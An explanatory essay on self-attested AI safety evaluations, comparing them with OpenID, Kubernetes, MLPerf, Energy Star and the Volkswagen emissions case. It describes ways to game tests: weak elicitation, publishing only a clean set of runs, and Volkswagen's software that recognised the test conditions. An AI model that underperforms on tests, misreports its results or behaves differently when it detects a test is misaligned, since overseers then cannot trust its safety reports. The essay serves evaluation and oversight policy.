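# Developer self-attestation of AI safety tests and the role of published test records

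## What is self-attestation of AI safety tests?

Self-attestation is a developer's formal statement that its AI system went through safety tests and met stated criteria. Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before release, and in most cases their own staff choose the tasks, give them to the model, grade the results and write the report. Outsiders usually can't run the same test on the same model, so they have to judge the claim by what the developer publishes and by what it stands to lose if the claim is false.

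Self-attestation is older than AI. Suppliers in telecommunications, transport and consumer goods have long vouched for their own products, and standards bodies have defined precise terms for the practice.

### First, second and third parties

That vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard ISO/IEC 17000 of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in detail or in general terms.

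The type of assessment depends on who tests the product. First-party assessment is done by the supplier, and second-party assessment by a buyer or user, or someone acting in their interest. Third-party assessment is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. For an AI model, the developer is the first party, and a hospital that tries out the model before paying for it is a second party. A laboratory with no stake on either side would be a third party.

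Whether an assessment counts as first-party depends more on who controls the work than on which company does it. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. So if an AI developer hires an outside firm to attack its model and controls how the firm does the work, the result may well count as first-party assessment. ISO/IEC also place a product's investors and advertisers on the supplier's side, but they list regulators that protect consumers and the public as second parties, since these regulators represent the people who use the product. Discussions of AI often call any outsider a third party, which obscures these distinctions.

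### The declaration and the file behind it

Attestation means issuing a statement that a product has been shown to meet its requirements. ISO/IEC calls a supplier's own attestation a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the first part of standard 17050 on suppliers' declarations, deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers might confuse it with the work of certification bodies. The term is still used, for instance in the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Certification Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, where it covers suppliers of login software who test their own deployments.

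A declaration of conformity has two jobs. It assures the reader that a particular object meets particular requirements, and it makes clear who answers for that. The document must therefore carry:

- a unique identification of the declaration itself
- the issuer's name and contact details
- a description of the object
- the statement of conformity, with the standards or other requirements that it refers to
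- the date and place of issue
- the signature and function of an authorised person
- any limits on the declaration's validity

Some of the rules behind this form would place heavy demands on AI developers. The supplier must base the declaration on an actual assessment, such as a test or an audit, but may carry out that assessment alone. Citing an outside assessor does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. ISO/IEC recommend that one person review the results and a different person sign. A declaration that covers products delivered over a period must hold for each one as delivered. This would be difficult for an AI service whose developer may change the model, or the software around it, many times under one product name. The supplier also needs procedures for re-examining the declaration when the product or the standard changes, and is responsible for suspending or withdrawing it.

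The second part of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004) covers the supporting evidence, which the supplier keeps in a file separate from the declaration. The file holds design documents, test methods, results and an evaluation of those results that includes any deviations, where these apply. It also identifies whoever did the assessment and gives their qualifications. The supplier must keep the file traceable to the declaration and show it to the relevant regulators on request, but can choose whether to show it to anyone else. ISO/IEC justify keeping the file by saying that people may accept a declaration more readily if the supplier has retained the evidence and will produce it when asked. ISO lists both parts of the 2004 standard as confirmed, so the text is still in force.

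### The test, the record and the signed statement

A self-attestation combines a test, a published record of the test, and a signed statement about it. Readers easily confuse the three, but each supports a different conclusion.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Establishing whether the results satisfy a requirement takes two more steps, a review of the results and then a decision. If the company doesn't share the results, even a good test informs only the people who ran or watched it.

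The developer publishes a record of the test that includes the protocol, the configuration, the scores and sometimes the logs, which are step-by-step accounts of single runs. With a full record, a reader can recompute the score, notice a task that measures the wrong thing, or catch a grader's mistake. But a reader cannot tell from the record alone whether it is complete, or whether the model in the logs is the one the developer now sells.

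A signed statement records who claimed what, about which product, and on which date, so others can hold the signer to the claim. The OpenID Foundation warns its signers that they risk their reputation and may become liable to people who rely on the claim. But a signature is not evidence that the claim is true, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The statement's legal force depends on applicable law, including recent statutes that require some large AI developers to publish safety information.

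A signed attestation and a published test record are stronger together than either is alone, because the signer has a reason to keep the record honest and the record gives outsiders a chance to catch a false statement. However, they don't make up for a weak test, regardless of how fully the developer documents it or who signs.

### From a safety evaluation to a release decision

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, behaves badly or resists misuse. Evaluators might check whether the model can break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, or whether its safeguards work when a user tries to persuade it to help with a weapon.

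The procedure is much the same in each case. Evaluators write a set of tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Software called a harness gives the model the tasks and tools and limits its time or computing. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators usually have it attempt each task several times. A person, a program or another AI model then grades the attempts, and the score is the share that succeeded.

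In an ordinary performance test, a developer gets better publicity by working hard to bring out its model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, and elicitation tends to raise the score. A model can therefore look safe because it lacks the ability or because nobody tried very hard to find it.

Large developers compare such results with thresholds they set in advance in their own policies, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff weigh the scores together with other evidence and expert judgement. The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards, restrict access or hold it back. The developer summarises the tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a release, so the public normally sees the scores only after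 the company has made its decision.

Self-attestation of AI safety tests differs from the ISO/IEC scheme in two ways. First, a maker of electrical goods typically declares conformity with requirements that a standards body or a government wrote, whereas an AI developer has often written both the test and the threshold, and then decides for itself whether the model stayed below that threshold. Second, the claim that a model is safe to release can at most be validated, not verified. ISO/IEC use "verification" only for confirming that claims about past events or results are true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. A test score can be verified because it is a past result, but the safety claim is about what many people will do with the model in conditions that nobody has tested.

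### From FactSheets to system cards

In August 2018, IBM researchers proposed extending the supplier's declaration to AI. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) asked every supplier of an AI service to complete a document on the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data, model versions and test results behind it). Sample questions included which datasets the supplier had tested the service on, how it had tested, and whether it had checked for robustness against adversarial attacks. The document covers the whole service that a customer uses, not only the model inside it, partly because safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

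The proposal was stricter in some ways than most of what came later. A supplier could add results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and every change to the service would require a new version, creating a permanent history. Arnold and colleagues also objected to letting suppliers choose their own metrics and test conditions, since a supplier may choose those that make the service look good. They proposed standardising the metrics and defining each one precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results, which would spare suppliers the burden of third-party testing. This is a good argument, but it is much weaker when customers cannot rerun the test.

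The FactSheets paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first. It argued that compulsory outside checks on immature requirements might stifle a young industry, and that suppliers would take part anyway to win customers' trust. It predicted that third-party certification would be used mainly for services with the very highest stakes, by analogy with children's products, which US rules require an approved laboratory to test. It acknowledged the counter-argument that industry self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation. Both of its worked examples, a fingerprint verification service and a service that finds trending topics on social media, were fictitious, so the paper offers no evidence of how real suppliers would behave.

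Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon after IBM's first draft, caught on instead. A model card reports how a model performs under a variety of conditions and what uses its makers intend. It need not declare conformity with any requirement, and no officer has to sign it, which probably helped the format spread. OpenAI later used the name "system card" for reports that cover a model together with the safeguards around it, including reports on the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers now publish similar reports under one name or the other. These reports have become the main public account of developers' safety tests, although outsiders can check only some of what is in them.

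### A hypothetical claim: 0 of 60

Suppose a developer states in its system card that its new model succeeded in 0 of 60 attempts at a dangerous task.

Even if the claim is true, it is weaker than it looks. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on a single attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^60. If *p* is 1%, this is about 55%, so the model is more likely than not to fail all 60 attempts. If *p* is 5%, it is about 4.6%. Sixty failures therefore make a success rate well above 5% implausible but do very little to rule out 1%, which may still matter if a malicious user can keep trying.

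To rely on the claim, a reader would also need answers to these questions:

- Which version of the model did the developer test? Developers often test several snapshots during training and go on changing the model afterwards. A result from an early snapshot may not hold for the version on sale.
- Which tasks did it use? Sixty attempts at one task and twenty attempts at each of three variants support different conclusions. A zero also means little if the task was faulty, or so hard that no plausible model could have done it.
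- Which harness did it use? A model that cannot run code, or that has only a few minutes, may fail at something it would manage with better tools and a larger computing budget.
- How many other runs did it make? Take a model with a true success rate of 5%. One set of 60 attempts has a 4.6% chance of coming out clean, but if the developer runs ten such sets, the chance that at least one of them is clean rises to about 38%. Publishing only the clean set would be accurate and badly misleading.
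- Who graded the attempts, and by what rule? The grader may have counted a nearly complete attack as a failure. If the model refused to try, that would also score zero, and it would leave open what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.
- Who signed? A named officer with authority over the release has more to lose than an unnamed team. It also matters whether the signer was the only person to review the results.

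Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They argue for independent audits, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in the conclusion. Their distinction between missing conditions and withheld findings is still useful. An attentive reader can notice that a report doesn't describe the harness and ask about it. But if the developer did ten sets of runs and reported only the one that scored "0 of 60", the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

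## How does self-certification work in open standards?

Withholding failed runs does much less harm when the product is login software. A company whose software fails a conformance test can fix the bug and run the test again. Publishing only the last, successful run then misleads nobody, because the repaired software does pass.

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body, runs a certification programme for software that implements its standards. The best known of these, OpenID Connect, lets a website or app accept a login from another service. For example, a shop can let customers sign in with their Google accounts. Google is then the "OpenID provider" and the shop is the "relying party". The Foundation opened certification of providers to its own members in April 2015 and to everyone in January 2016, and relying parties got the same access in August 2017. The OpenID Foundation's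 *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program* (2026) reports more than 4,500 successful implementations, in countries including Brazil, the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States.

Before the programme existed, developers tested their products against each other's. Michael Jones, a Microsoft engineer who became secretary of the Foundation's board, helped organise five rounds of these tests with 20 implementations. He explains on his blog, self issued, that he wanted something more because participants could test the parts of the standard they liked and ignore the rest, whereas every certified product has to meet a set minimum. Biometric Update's *OpenID unveils first digital ID providers certified for VP, VCI interoperability* adds that when two systems fail to connect, the failure doesn't necessarily show what either side should change. A test written from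 the specification gives both sides the same reference.

### From a test run to a published certificate

The implementer (the company that built or runs the software) first chooses a conformance profile, a defined set of features that a product must support in a particular role. A provider might choose "Basic OP" for the ordinary login procedure and add "Config OP" if it also publishes its configuration for other software to read.

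The implementer then runs the tests for that profile. According to the OpenID Foundation's *About the Conformance Suite*, the test software is free and open source, and can run on the implementer's own machines or on the Foundation's servers. The Foundation also runs the newest version of the suite on vendor-supplied systems at least once every 24 hours, which helps it catch mistakes in the tests.

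Each test checks a narrow behavior. For example, after a user logs in, the provider gives the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for tokens that grant access. If somebody uses the code again, the provider should cancel those tokens, since the code may have been stolen. The test checks whether the tokens stop working, and repeating it should give the same result unless someone changes the software. Aloaha's *OpenID Connect Basic OP*, a vendor's page of its own test results, lists a pass for this test.

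Relying parties, the apps that receive the login response, are harder to test. The suite sends the app a faulty response, such as a token that names the wrong issuer, and the app should reject it. The developer must add at least one log or screenshot per test to show that the app detected the fault, presumably because the suite can't record what happens inside the app. This evidence comes from the developer's system, so it would be easier to fake than the suite's logs.

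The OpenID Foundation's *Steps for the Conformance Certification process* gives the rest of the procedure:

1. The implementer downloads its test logs as a zip file, one file for each profile.
2. It pays the fee, or requests an invoice, and receives a payment code.
3. It fills in an online form with the company's name, the product and its version, a contact person and the person who will sign. It attaches the logs to the form.
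4. The signer receives the declaration of conformance by email and signs it electronically. The Foundation won't process the request until this happens.
5. The request joins a queue for review, and the Foundation either approves it or contacts the implementer about problems.
6. The Foundation publishes the certification on its website.

The OpenID Foundation's *Submission of Results for OP Certification* adds rules about the contents. Every test must have finished, but results with warnings are acceptable, so a certified product may still have flaws. The declaration must give a version number. A service without version numbers can use a label such as "June 2021 Release", which at least ties the claim to a point in time. The signer must be authorised to sign and must work for the implementer. An outside consultant can't sign, even one who did all the testing, so the company can't pass responsibility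 for the claim to a contractor.

The declaration must also name the Foundation's test server and the version of the suite. This suggests that the logs normally come from that server, although developers can run the tests elsewhere during development. If so, the Foundation has its own copy to compare with what the implementer submits. Few AI developers let an outsider check their safety tests in this way.

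The OpenID Foundation charges low fees for self-certification. Its *Self-Certification Fee Schedule* sets them at $700 for members and $3,500 for non-members for each new OpenID Connect deployment, and one payment covers as many profiles as the implementer completes in that calendar year. For FAPI, a stricter security profile that open banking schemes use, the fees are $1,000 and $5,000. Open-source projects may pay nothing. According to the Foundation's *Third-Party Support Certification Policy*, the fees don't cover the cost of the programme. The Foundation therefore has less reason to be lenient with paying customers than a certifier that depended on fees would, although it does want people to adopt its standards.

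*OpenID Certification Program* (Jones, 2018) describes the OpenID Foundation's review as a check that the application is complete, while more recent announcements describe it as a review of the logs. The Foundation doesn't test the product itself under the published procedure in either case. A reviewer can notice a missing test, a wrong profile name or an unsigned declaration, but can't tell from the paperwork whether the implementer sells the same software that it tested.

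Some contractors on the certification team, which reviews submissions, also work privately as consultants to companies that want to certify. One of them, Joseph Heenan, leads the team, and his firm has assisted more than 40 banks. When a company hires a team member to help with its submission, a different member reviews it. This is a sensible precaution, but team members still review the work of their colleagues' clients. This overlap matters less than it would in most certification schemes because reviewers have so little discretion. The logs show whether the tests passed, and anyone can read them after publication.

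### What the public sees, and for how long

Each entry on the Foundation's list links to the test logs and the signed declaration. The Foundation publishes the logs in full, including any login credentials and private keys they contain, so it advises implementers to disable these before submitting.

Failed tests mostly stay private. Under the OpenID Foundation's *Certification Conformance Testing Disclosure and Reporting Policy*, the Foundation collects the results of every test on its service and the tester's identity, but it doesn't normally give outsiders anything that would identify the tester. The policy makes an exception for regulated sectors, such as banking, where a legally appointed body manages the introduction of the standard. That body can ask for sector-wide totals of tests passed and failed. It can see a named company's results only if the company consents, and a company that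 refuses can still certify.

The OpenID Foundation's FAQ says that data from OpenID Connect certification runs is public, and that data from FAPI runs is by default visible only to the tester and the certification team. It isn't clear how the first statement fits with the stricter policy on failed runs. According to both documents, successful certifications are public, along with the data behind them. The public record is therefore a record of successes, and nobody could use it to work out how often software fails at the first attempt. Customers don't need that figure to know whether the current version conforms.

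Certifications do not expire. Each certificate includes its date, and readers have to judge for themselves how much has changed since. The tests change too, because the Foundation writes new tests when it sees defects in test runs. An old certificate may rest on a less demanding suite than a recent one, so it is useful that the declaration records the suite's version.

Each certification covers only one deployment, and each endpoint (the network address where software answers requests) counts as a separate deployment. A company that runs the same login software at two addresses must therefore certify each one and pay a fee for each. The rule makes sense because configuration can break conformance even when the code is identical. If AI developers followed it, they would have to certify a model separately for each product that gives it different tools, instructions or safeguards.

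The certificate lasts indefinitely, but an implementer can lose the right to advertise it. The OpenID Foundation's *Trademark Usage Policy* (2026) lets an implementer use the "OpenID Certified" mark only for the deployment it certified, and only in a way that doesn't imply the Foundation's endorsement. On a website, the mark must link to the Foundation's certification page. The implementer has to take the mark down if the certification stops being accurate. If the implementer doesn't comply, the Foundation can sue for trademark infringement or breach of contract, or refer the matter to the US Federal Trade Commission as a possible deceptive practice. The Foundation may also audit how companies use its marks. The policy doesn't let it audit the software, so someone else would probably have to notice that a certified product had stopped conforming.

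### Why the Foundation thinks the result deserves trust

The FAQ concedes that a self-certification is as trustworthy as the company making it, "discounted, perhaps, by the self-interest involved". As a counterweight to this self-interest, it cites the reputational and legal risks that signers take on, including under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Jones also cites reputation, along with the fact that anyone can scrutinise the logs.

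These are reasons to expect honesty, but they don't measure it. Jones reports that the programme uncovered numerous problems before deployment, including potential security vulnerabilities. He also quotes an engineer at CZ.NIC, which runs the Czech internet domain, who had fixed an "enormous number of bugs" with the help of the tests. Both statements come from slides promoting the programme. Even if accurate, they show that the tests are useful to the companies that run them, not whether companies tell the truth in their declarations.

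I expect false declarations to be rare here, mainly because they would be easy to expose. A customer or competitor who can connect a test app to the provider can run the same free suite against the same service. If the tests fail, they can compare their logs with the published ones, and they know who signed the declaration. Reputation and liability are much stronger deterrents when a false declaration is easy to detect.

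The certificate is also limited to the provider's behaviour in the protocol, which is all that the profile covers and all that the supplier signs for. A provider can conform perfectly to OpenID Connect and still store its customers' data carelessly.

### The extension to digital credentials in 2026

In 2026 the Foundation extended self-certification to digital identity wallets, the apps that hold electronic versions of documents such as driving licences. The new tests cover two specifications in combination with a stricter set of security requirements, the High Assurance Interoperability Profile. OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance governs how an issuer, such as a government agency, puts a credential into a wallet. OpenID for Verifiable Presentations governs how the wallet shows the credential to a verifier, for instance to prove that its owner is over 18.

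The launch was late. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Credential self-certification to launch Feb 2026* (2025) set a date of 26 February, but the programme opened only on 7 August. The intervening work was largely on the tests. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID4VP and OpenID4VCI conformance tests are complete and open for self-certification* (2026) describes how implementers had tried out the specifications and the test suites at a series of events:

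- In May 2025, wallets and verifiers ran 153 of 224 possible pairings, and over 90% passed.
- In July 2025, seven issuers and five wallet providers tested 47 pairs, of which 87% passed.
- In November 2025, with the stricter security profile, presentation passed 98% of the time. Issuance passed only 73% of the time in one configuration and 82% in another.

The lower issuance figures show that test suites also need testing. A failed pairing might mean a faulty product, an ambiguous specification or a bad test, and the Foundation's working group had to sort these out before companies could sensibly sign declarations. In July 2026, the group confirmed that the suites were ready. By late September, Biometric Update had named 16 companies and individual developers that had self-certified as wallets, issuers or verifiers, including Authlete, Meeco and the head of engineering at Singpass, Singapore's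 national digital identity service.

In the OpenID Foundation's self-certification, the implementer runs the tests and signs the declaration. An outside body supplies the tests, reviews the submission and publishes the record, but in ISO/IEC terms this is still a first-party assessment. The Foundation (2026) therefore somewhat overstated what certification adds when it wrote in a press release that implementers had previously been unable to show compliance "through an independent third party".

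The OpenID Foundation intended to follow self-certification with independent testing. In March 2026 it named five organisations that had agreed to act as testing service providers, including the FIDO Alliance and BixeLab, and planned to start the service in the second quarter. Its *OIDF sets the stage for independent oversight of conformance testing* announced a partnership with the Kantara Initiative to oversee the programme. The Foundation attributes the change to countries' different regulatory needs and the need to scale the work. It doesn't suggest that suppliers have been cheating, but it evidently expects some governments to want someone other than the supplier to run the tests, even when the tests are free and the product is easy to reach. Governments can also make self-certification mandatory, as in Brazil, where it began as a voluntary programme and is now a condition of taking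 part in open banking.

### Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across many computers. Many companies sell their own versions, and customers want an application that works on one version to work on the others. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, started the Certified Kubernetes programme in 2017 for this reason.

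Here too, the supplier runs the tests. Under CNCF's submission instructions, it then opens a pull request (a proposal to add files) in a public GitHub repository. The files are the full test log, machine-readable results, a product description and instructions for reproducing the run. Automated checks look for missing or failed tests. Anyone can read the reviewers' comments and follow the review as it happens, whereas OpenID's logs become public only after approval.

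Each certification applies to a particular version of Kubernetes, and CNCF expects suppliers that want to stay certified to offer a newer version at least once a year. CNCF also tells customers that they can confirm a product's conformance themselves by running the same test application.

Kubernetes developers allow a test into the conformance suite only after it has run for at least two weeks without switching between passing and failing for no clear reason. This rule is a large part of why the results are so easy to reproduce. AI evaluators can't exclude unstable tests in the same way, because if a model helps with a dangerous request one time in fifty, dropping the test would discard that finding.

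### MLPerf, where results vary from run to run

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a closer comparison. It measures how fast computer systems train AI models or run trained ones. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results.

In the training benchmarks, the score is the time a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. Training starts from random numbers, so the same system can take noticeably longer on one run than on the next. A company could exploit this by running the benchmark many times and submitting its luckiest run. MLCommons's training rules make that difficult:

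- The rules fix the number of runs in advance for each benchmark. The submitter drops the fastest and the slowest run and averages the rest.
- One run that never reaches the target quality can count as the slowest. Two such runs invalidate the result.
- Submitters can't pick favourable random numbers. They have to take the starting value from a source such as the computer's clock.
- Reviewers compare how quickly the model learned with a set of reference runs, and a model that learned suspiciously fast fails the check.

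Averaging ten independent runs reduces the random spread by roughly a factor of three. Noisier benchmarks need more runs. MLCommons required 40 for a benchmark that involved marking out tumours in medical scans, and dropped the four fastest and the four slowest.

Submitters also have to share their code and logs, and they review each other's submissions before MLCommons publishes the results. As rivals, they have the expertise to spot a trick and a commercial reason to look for one. They may also share an interest in keeping the benchmark respectable, which could lead them either to expose a violation or to keep quiet about it when it would embarrass them all.

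For the benchmarks that measure trained models, MLCommons may also audit up to two submissions in each round, one drawn at random and one that the review committee chooses. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the submitter. The submitter must show that it followed the rules, and provides software, documents and access to the machine under a confidentiality agreement. If 20 companies are eligible and each is equally likely to be drawn, a company has a 5% chance of a random audit in any one round, and about a 19% chance of at least one over four rounds. That isn't high, but a company can't know beforehand which submission will be audited.

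MLPerf shows that self-run tests can be credible even when their results are random, if someone sets the number of runs and how to combine them before the results come in. A similar rule would address much of the problem of a developer running ten sets of 60 attempts and publishing only one clean set. The audit also suggests a way to check a product that the supplier won't release to the public.

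MLCommons can discard extreme runs because it wants to know a system's typical speed. This practice doesn't carry over to tests for dangerous abilities, where the extreme run may be the one that matters. If a model fails to break into a network nine times and succeeds on the tenth, discarding the tenth run would hide the fact that it can break in.

Chip benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities also create opposite incentives. A chip maker that tunes its system badly gets a worse score and harms only itself, so MLCommons can leave tuning to the submitter and concentrate on catching inflated scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, poor elicitation benefits the developer, so reviewers would need to look for weak effort, which leaves fewer traces in a log than a forbidden shortcut does.

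### The properties that do the work

The schemes handle review and expiry differently, but they rely on mostly the same features. Frontier safety evaluations, which developers run on their most capable models, have few of these features in full.

| Property | What it contributes | Does a frontier safety evaluation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public specification | Everyone knows in advance what counts as a pass | Partly: developers publish thresholds, but write them themselves and often in broad terms |
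| Public tests | Outsiders can judge the tests and run them | Partly: some benchmarks are public, but many tests of dangerous abilities are not |
| Near-deterministic pass or fail | A different result on a rerun points to a real problem | No: model outputs vary, and graders may disagree |
| A product outsiders can reach | Customers and rivals can check the claim | Partly: the public can use released models, but rarely the exact version and settings tested |
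| Complete logs | Readers can find missing tests and grading mistakes | Rarely: most reports give scores and selected examples |
| A named signatory | An identifiable person answers for the claim | Rarely: the company usually issues the report without an individual's signed declaration |

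## When can a supplier's own declaration be believed?

A signed declaration deters lying only if the signer expects to lose more from a lie than they would gain. Economists model this as a gamble. A supplier gains an amount G from a false claim and loses an amount L if someone exposes it, which happens with probability *p*. If the supplier keeps G either way, the false claim is worth G − *p*L on average, so it becomes unprofitable once *p* exceeds G/L.

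Suppose a supplier gains G = $10 million from a false declaration and loses L = $100 million if the lie is exposed. The chance of exposure must then be more than 10% to make lying unprofitable on average. At 5%, the supplier can expect to come out $5 million ahead, and at 20% it can expect to lose $10 million. If L is only $20 million, the chance must be more than 50%. If L is smaller than G, lying is profitable even when exposure is certain.

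If exposure also wipes out the gain, for instance because customers get refunds, the threshold for the chance of exposure falls slightly, to G/(G + L), or about 9% in the example.

### What raises and lowers each term

G is largest when the truth would keep the product off the market. It also rises when a label brings tax credits or government contracts, or when the supplier is racing a rival to launch. If the fault is cheap to fix, G is close to zero. Login software is an easy case in large part because repairing a bug usually costs less than hiding it.

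L includes fines, damages, recalls and lost sales of the company's other products. An established company has more to lose than a new one, but no company can lose more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets. Liability also deters less when the loss comes later. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 100 seven years from now is worth about 51 today, which raises the chance of exposure needed to deter a false declaration from 10% to nearly 20%. The managers who gained from the launch may also have left by then.

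For a false declaration to be exposed, someone outside has to test the product, the test has to reveal the fault, and the tester has to convince a regulator or the public. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance of exposure, *p*, is only 12.5%. Employees who know the truth can raise *p* by reporting it. The supplier acts on its own estimate of *p*, so a regulator that checks products secretly may catch liars but won't deter them.

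The condition applies only to deliberate lies. A supplier may believe a false claim because its test was bad, or because it didn't look hard for problems. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, a supplier can reduce its expected loss by not running a test that might reveal a problem.

### Why silence isn't always bad news

A supplier can also mislead people without lying, by leaving out bad results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that markets could deal with this. Their argument assumes that a seller can withhold facts about its product but can't lie about them, and that buyers know the seller has them.

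Suppose that products' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each supplier knows its own score. If every supplier stays silent, buyers assume an average of 50, so those above 50 gain by publishing. The suppliers that are still silent then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst supplier has nothing to gain. Buyers can then assume that a silent supplier has a score near 0, and no law has to force anyone to publish.

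The argument fails when buyers don't know whether a supplier has a test result. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analysed this case in 1985. Suppose that only half of the suppliers ran the test and buyers can't tell which half. A supplier with a poor score can hide among those that never tested, so it will stay silent whenever its score is below the score buyers assume a silent supplier would have. In this example, the cut-off is about 41. Even if 90% of suppliers ran the test, those that scored below about 24 would do best to say nothing.

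AI safety tests are closer to Dye's case. Outsiders don't usually know which tests a developer ran or how often, so if a developer publishes only its one clean set of runs, nothing appears to be missing. Readers can learn something from a missing result only if they know in advance which results to expect, as they do in the OpenID programme, where the conformance profile fixes the list of tests.

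### The case for letting suppliers vouch for themselves

The OpenID Foundation defends self-certification as easier, quicker and significantly cheaper than third-party certification. Speed matters for AI because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, acknowledge that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A developer's own staff can rerun a test the evening before a release, which would be hard for an outside firm to arrange.

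The developer also knows its product best. Its staff know how they trained the model, which weaknesses earlier versions had, and which tools bring out its full ability. An outsider with two weeks and ordinary access may bring out less of that ability and report that a dangerous model is harmless.

Some of the material is also sensitive. A full description of a test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and the details of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They also count the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems and consider the two most demanding of their four audit levels not yet feasible. If a government made outside certification compulsory now, developers would probably face either long waits or superficial audits.

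Third-party certification still requires trust in the supplier. The OpenID Foundation points out that an outside certificate is only as trustworthy as the certifier and the company that requested it. That company often chooses and pays the certifier and provides the documents.

These are good reasons for developers to run most of the tests, but weaker reasons to have no outside checks at all. An outsider who retests one product in ten adds little delay, and companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues note. They also cite the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries, though that record is more mixed than the phrase suggests.

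### Energy Star: a label for products that didn't exist

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency launched it in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. In most product categories, manufacturers reported their own efficiency figures and nobody verified them before the product got the label.

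*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Investigators set up four fake manufacturers, with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star certified 15 of them, rejected two, and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

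Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because the efficiency figures passed an automated check and nobody read the description. They approved an "air cleaner" even though the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When a dehumidifier seemed too efficient, officials questioned the figure but accepted the fake company's confirmation by email.

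A rule that requires outside testing gives little assurance if officials don't check with the outside tester. The two rejected products, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, belonged to categories in which a designated outside body had to vouch for the product, and officials followed this up. The air cleaner was also supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the company's word for it and never contacted the laboratory.

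In the deterrence condition, *G* was substantial because the label could bring federal purchases, tax credits and a share of nearly $300 million in state rebates. Two of the fake companies received enquiries from real buyers. *L* included criminal prosecution for false statements, although the warning on some forms cited the wrong title of the US Code. But *p* was close to zero at the application stage.

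GAO showed that lying was easy, but it didn't show that real manufacturers often lied. It also didn't examine the checks made after a product went on sale. Officials told GAO that manufacturers tested their rivals' products and reported violations, and complaints from competitors had led DOE to act over some LG refrigerators. GAO's fake companies didn't face this risk because rivals couldn't buy and test products that didn't exist. Even so, such checks catch a false claim only after customers have bought the product.

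In December 2009, before GAO reported, EPA announced plans for outside testing. Since January 2011, an outside certification body has had to approve each product (DOE 2011). ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* confirms that the rule still applies. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still run the tests if a recognised certifier witnesses or supervises them, according to *EPA ENERGY STAR Accreditation Program* by A2LA, which accredits laboratories.

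The reform also required certifiers to retest at least 10% of the basic models they certified, according to ENERGY STAR. EPA can nominate up to half of the products for testing, and certifiers must pick the rest at random. DOE also planned a programme to buy units from shops, keep manufacturers away from the tests, and give preference to new products, companies with earlier failures and unusually impressive claims. If selection were purely random, a 10% chance of a retest each year would only just match the threshold in the example with G = 10 and L = 100. Over three years, the chance of at least one retest would be about 27%.

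### Volkswagen: a product that recognised the test

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from EPA, according to EHS Today's *EPA: Volkswagen Deliberately Tried to Evade Clean Air Standards*. Manufacturers run most of the emissions tests behind these certificates, and EPA repeats some of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 passed, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

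Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to the government notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These follow a known pattern in the official test, which made the test easy to recognise. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

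Accurate records would not have exposed this, even if every log had been published and signed by a senior officer. The laboratory readings were real, and EPA could have repeated the procedure on the same car and got the same reassuring result.

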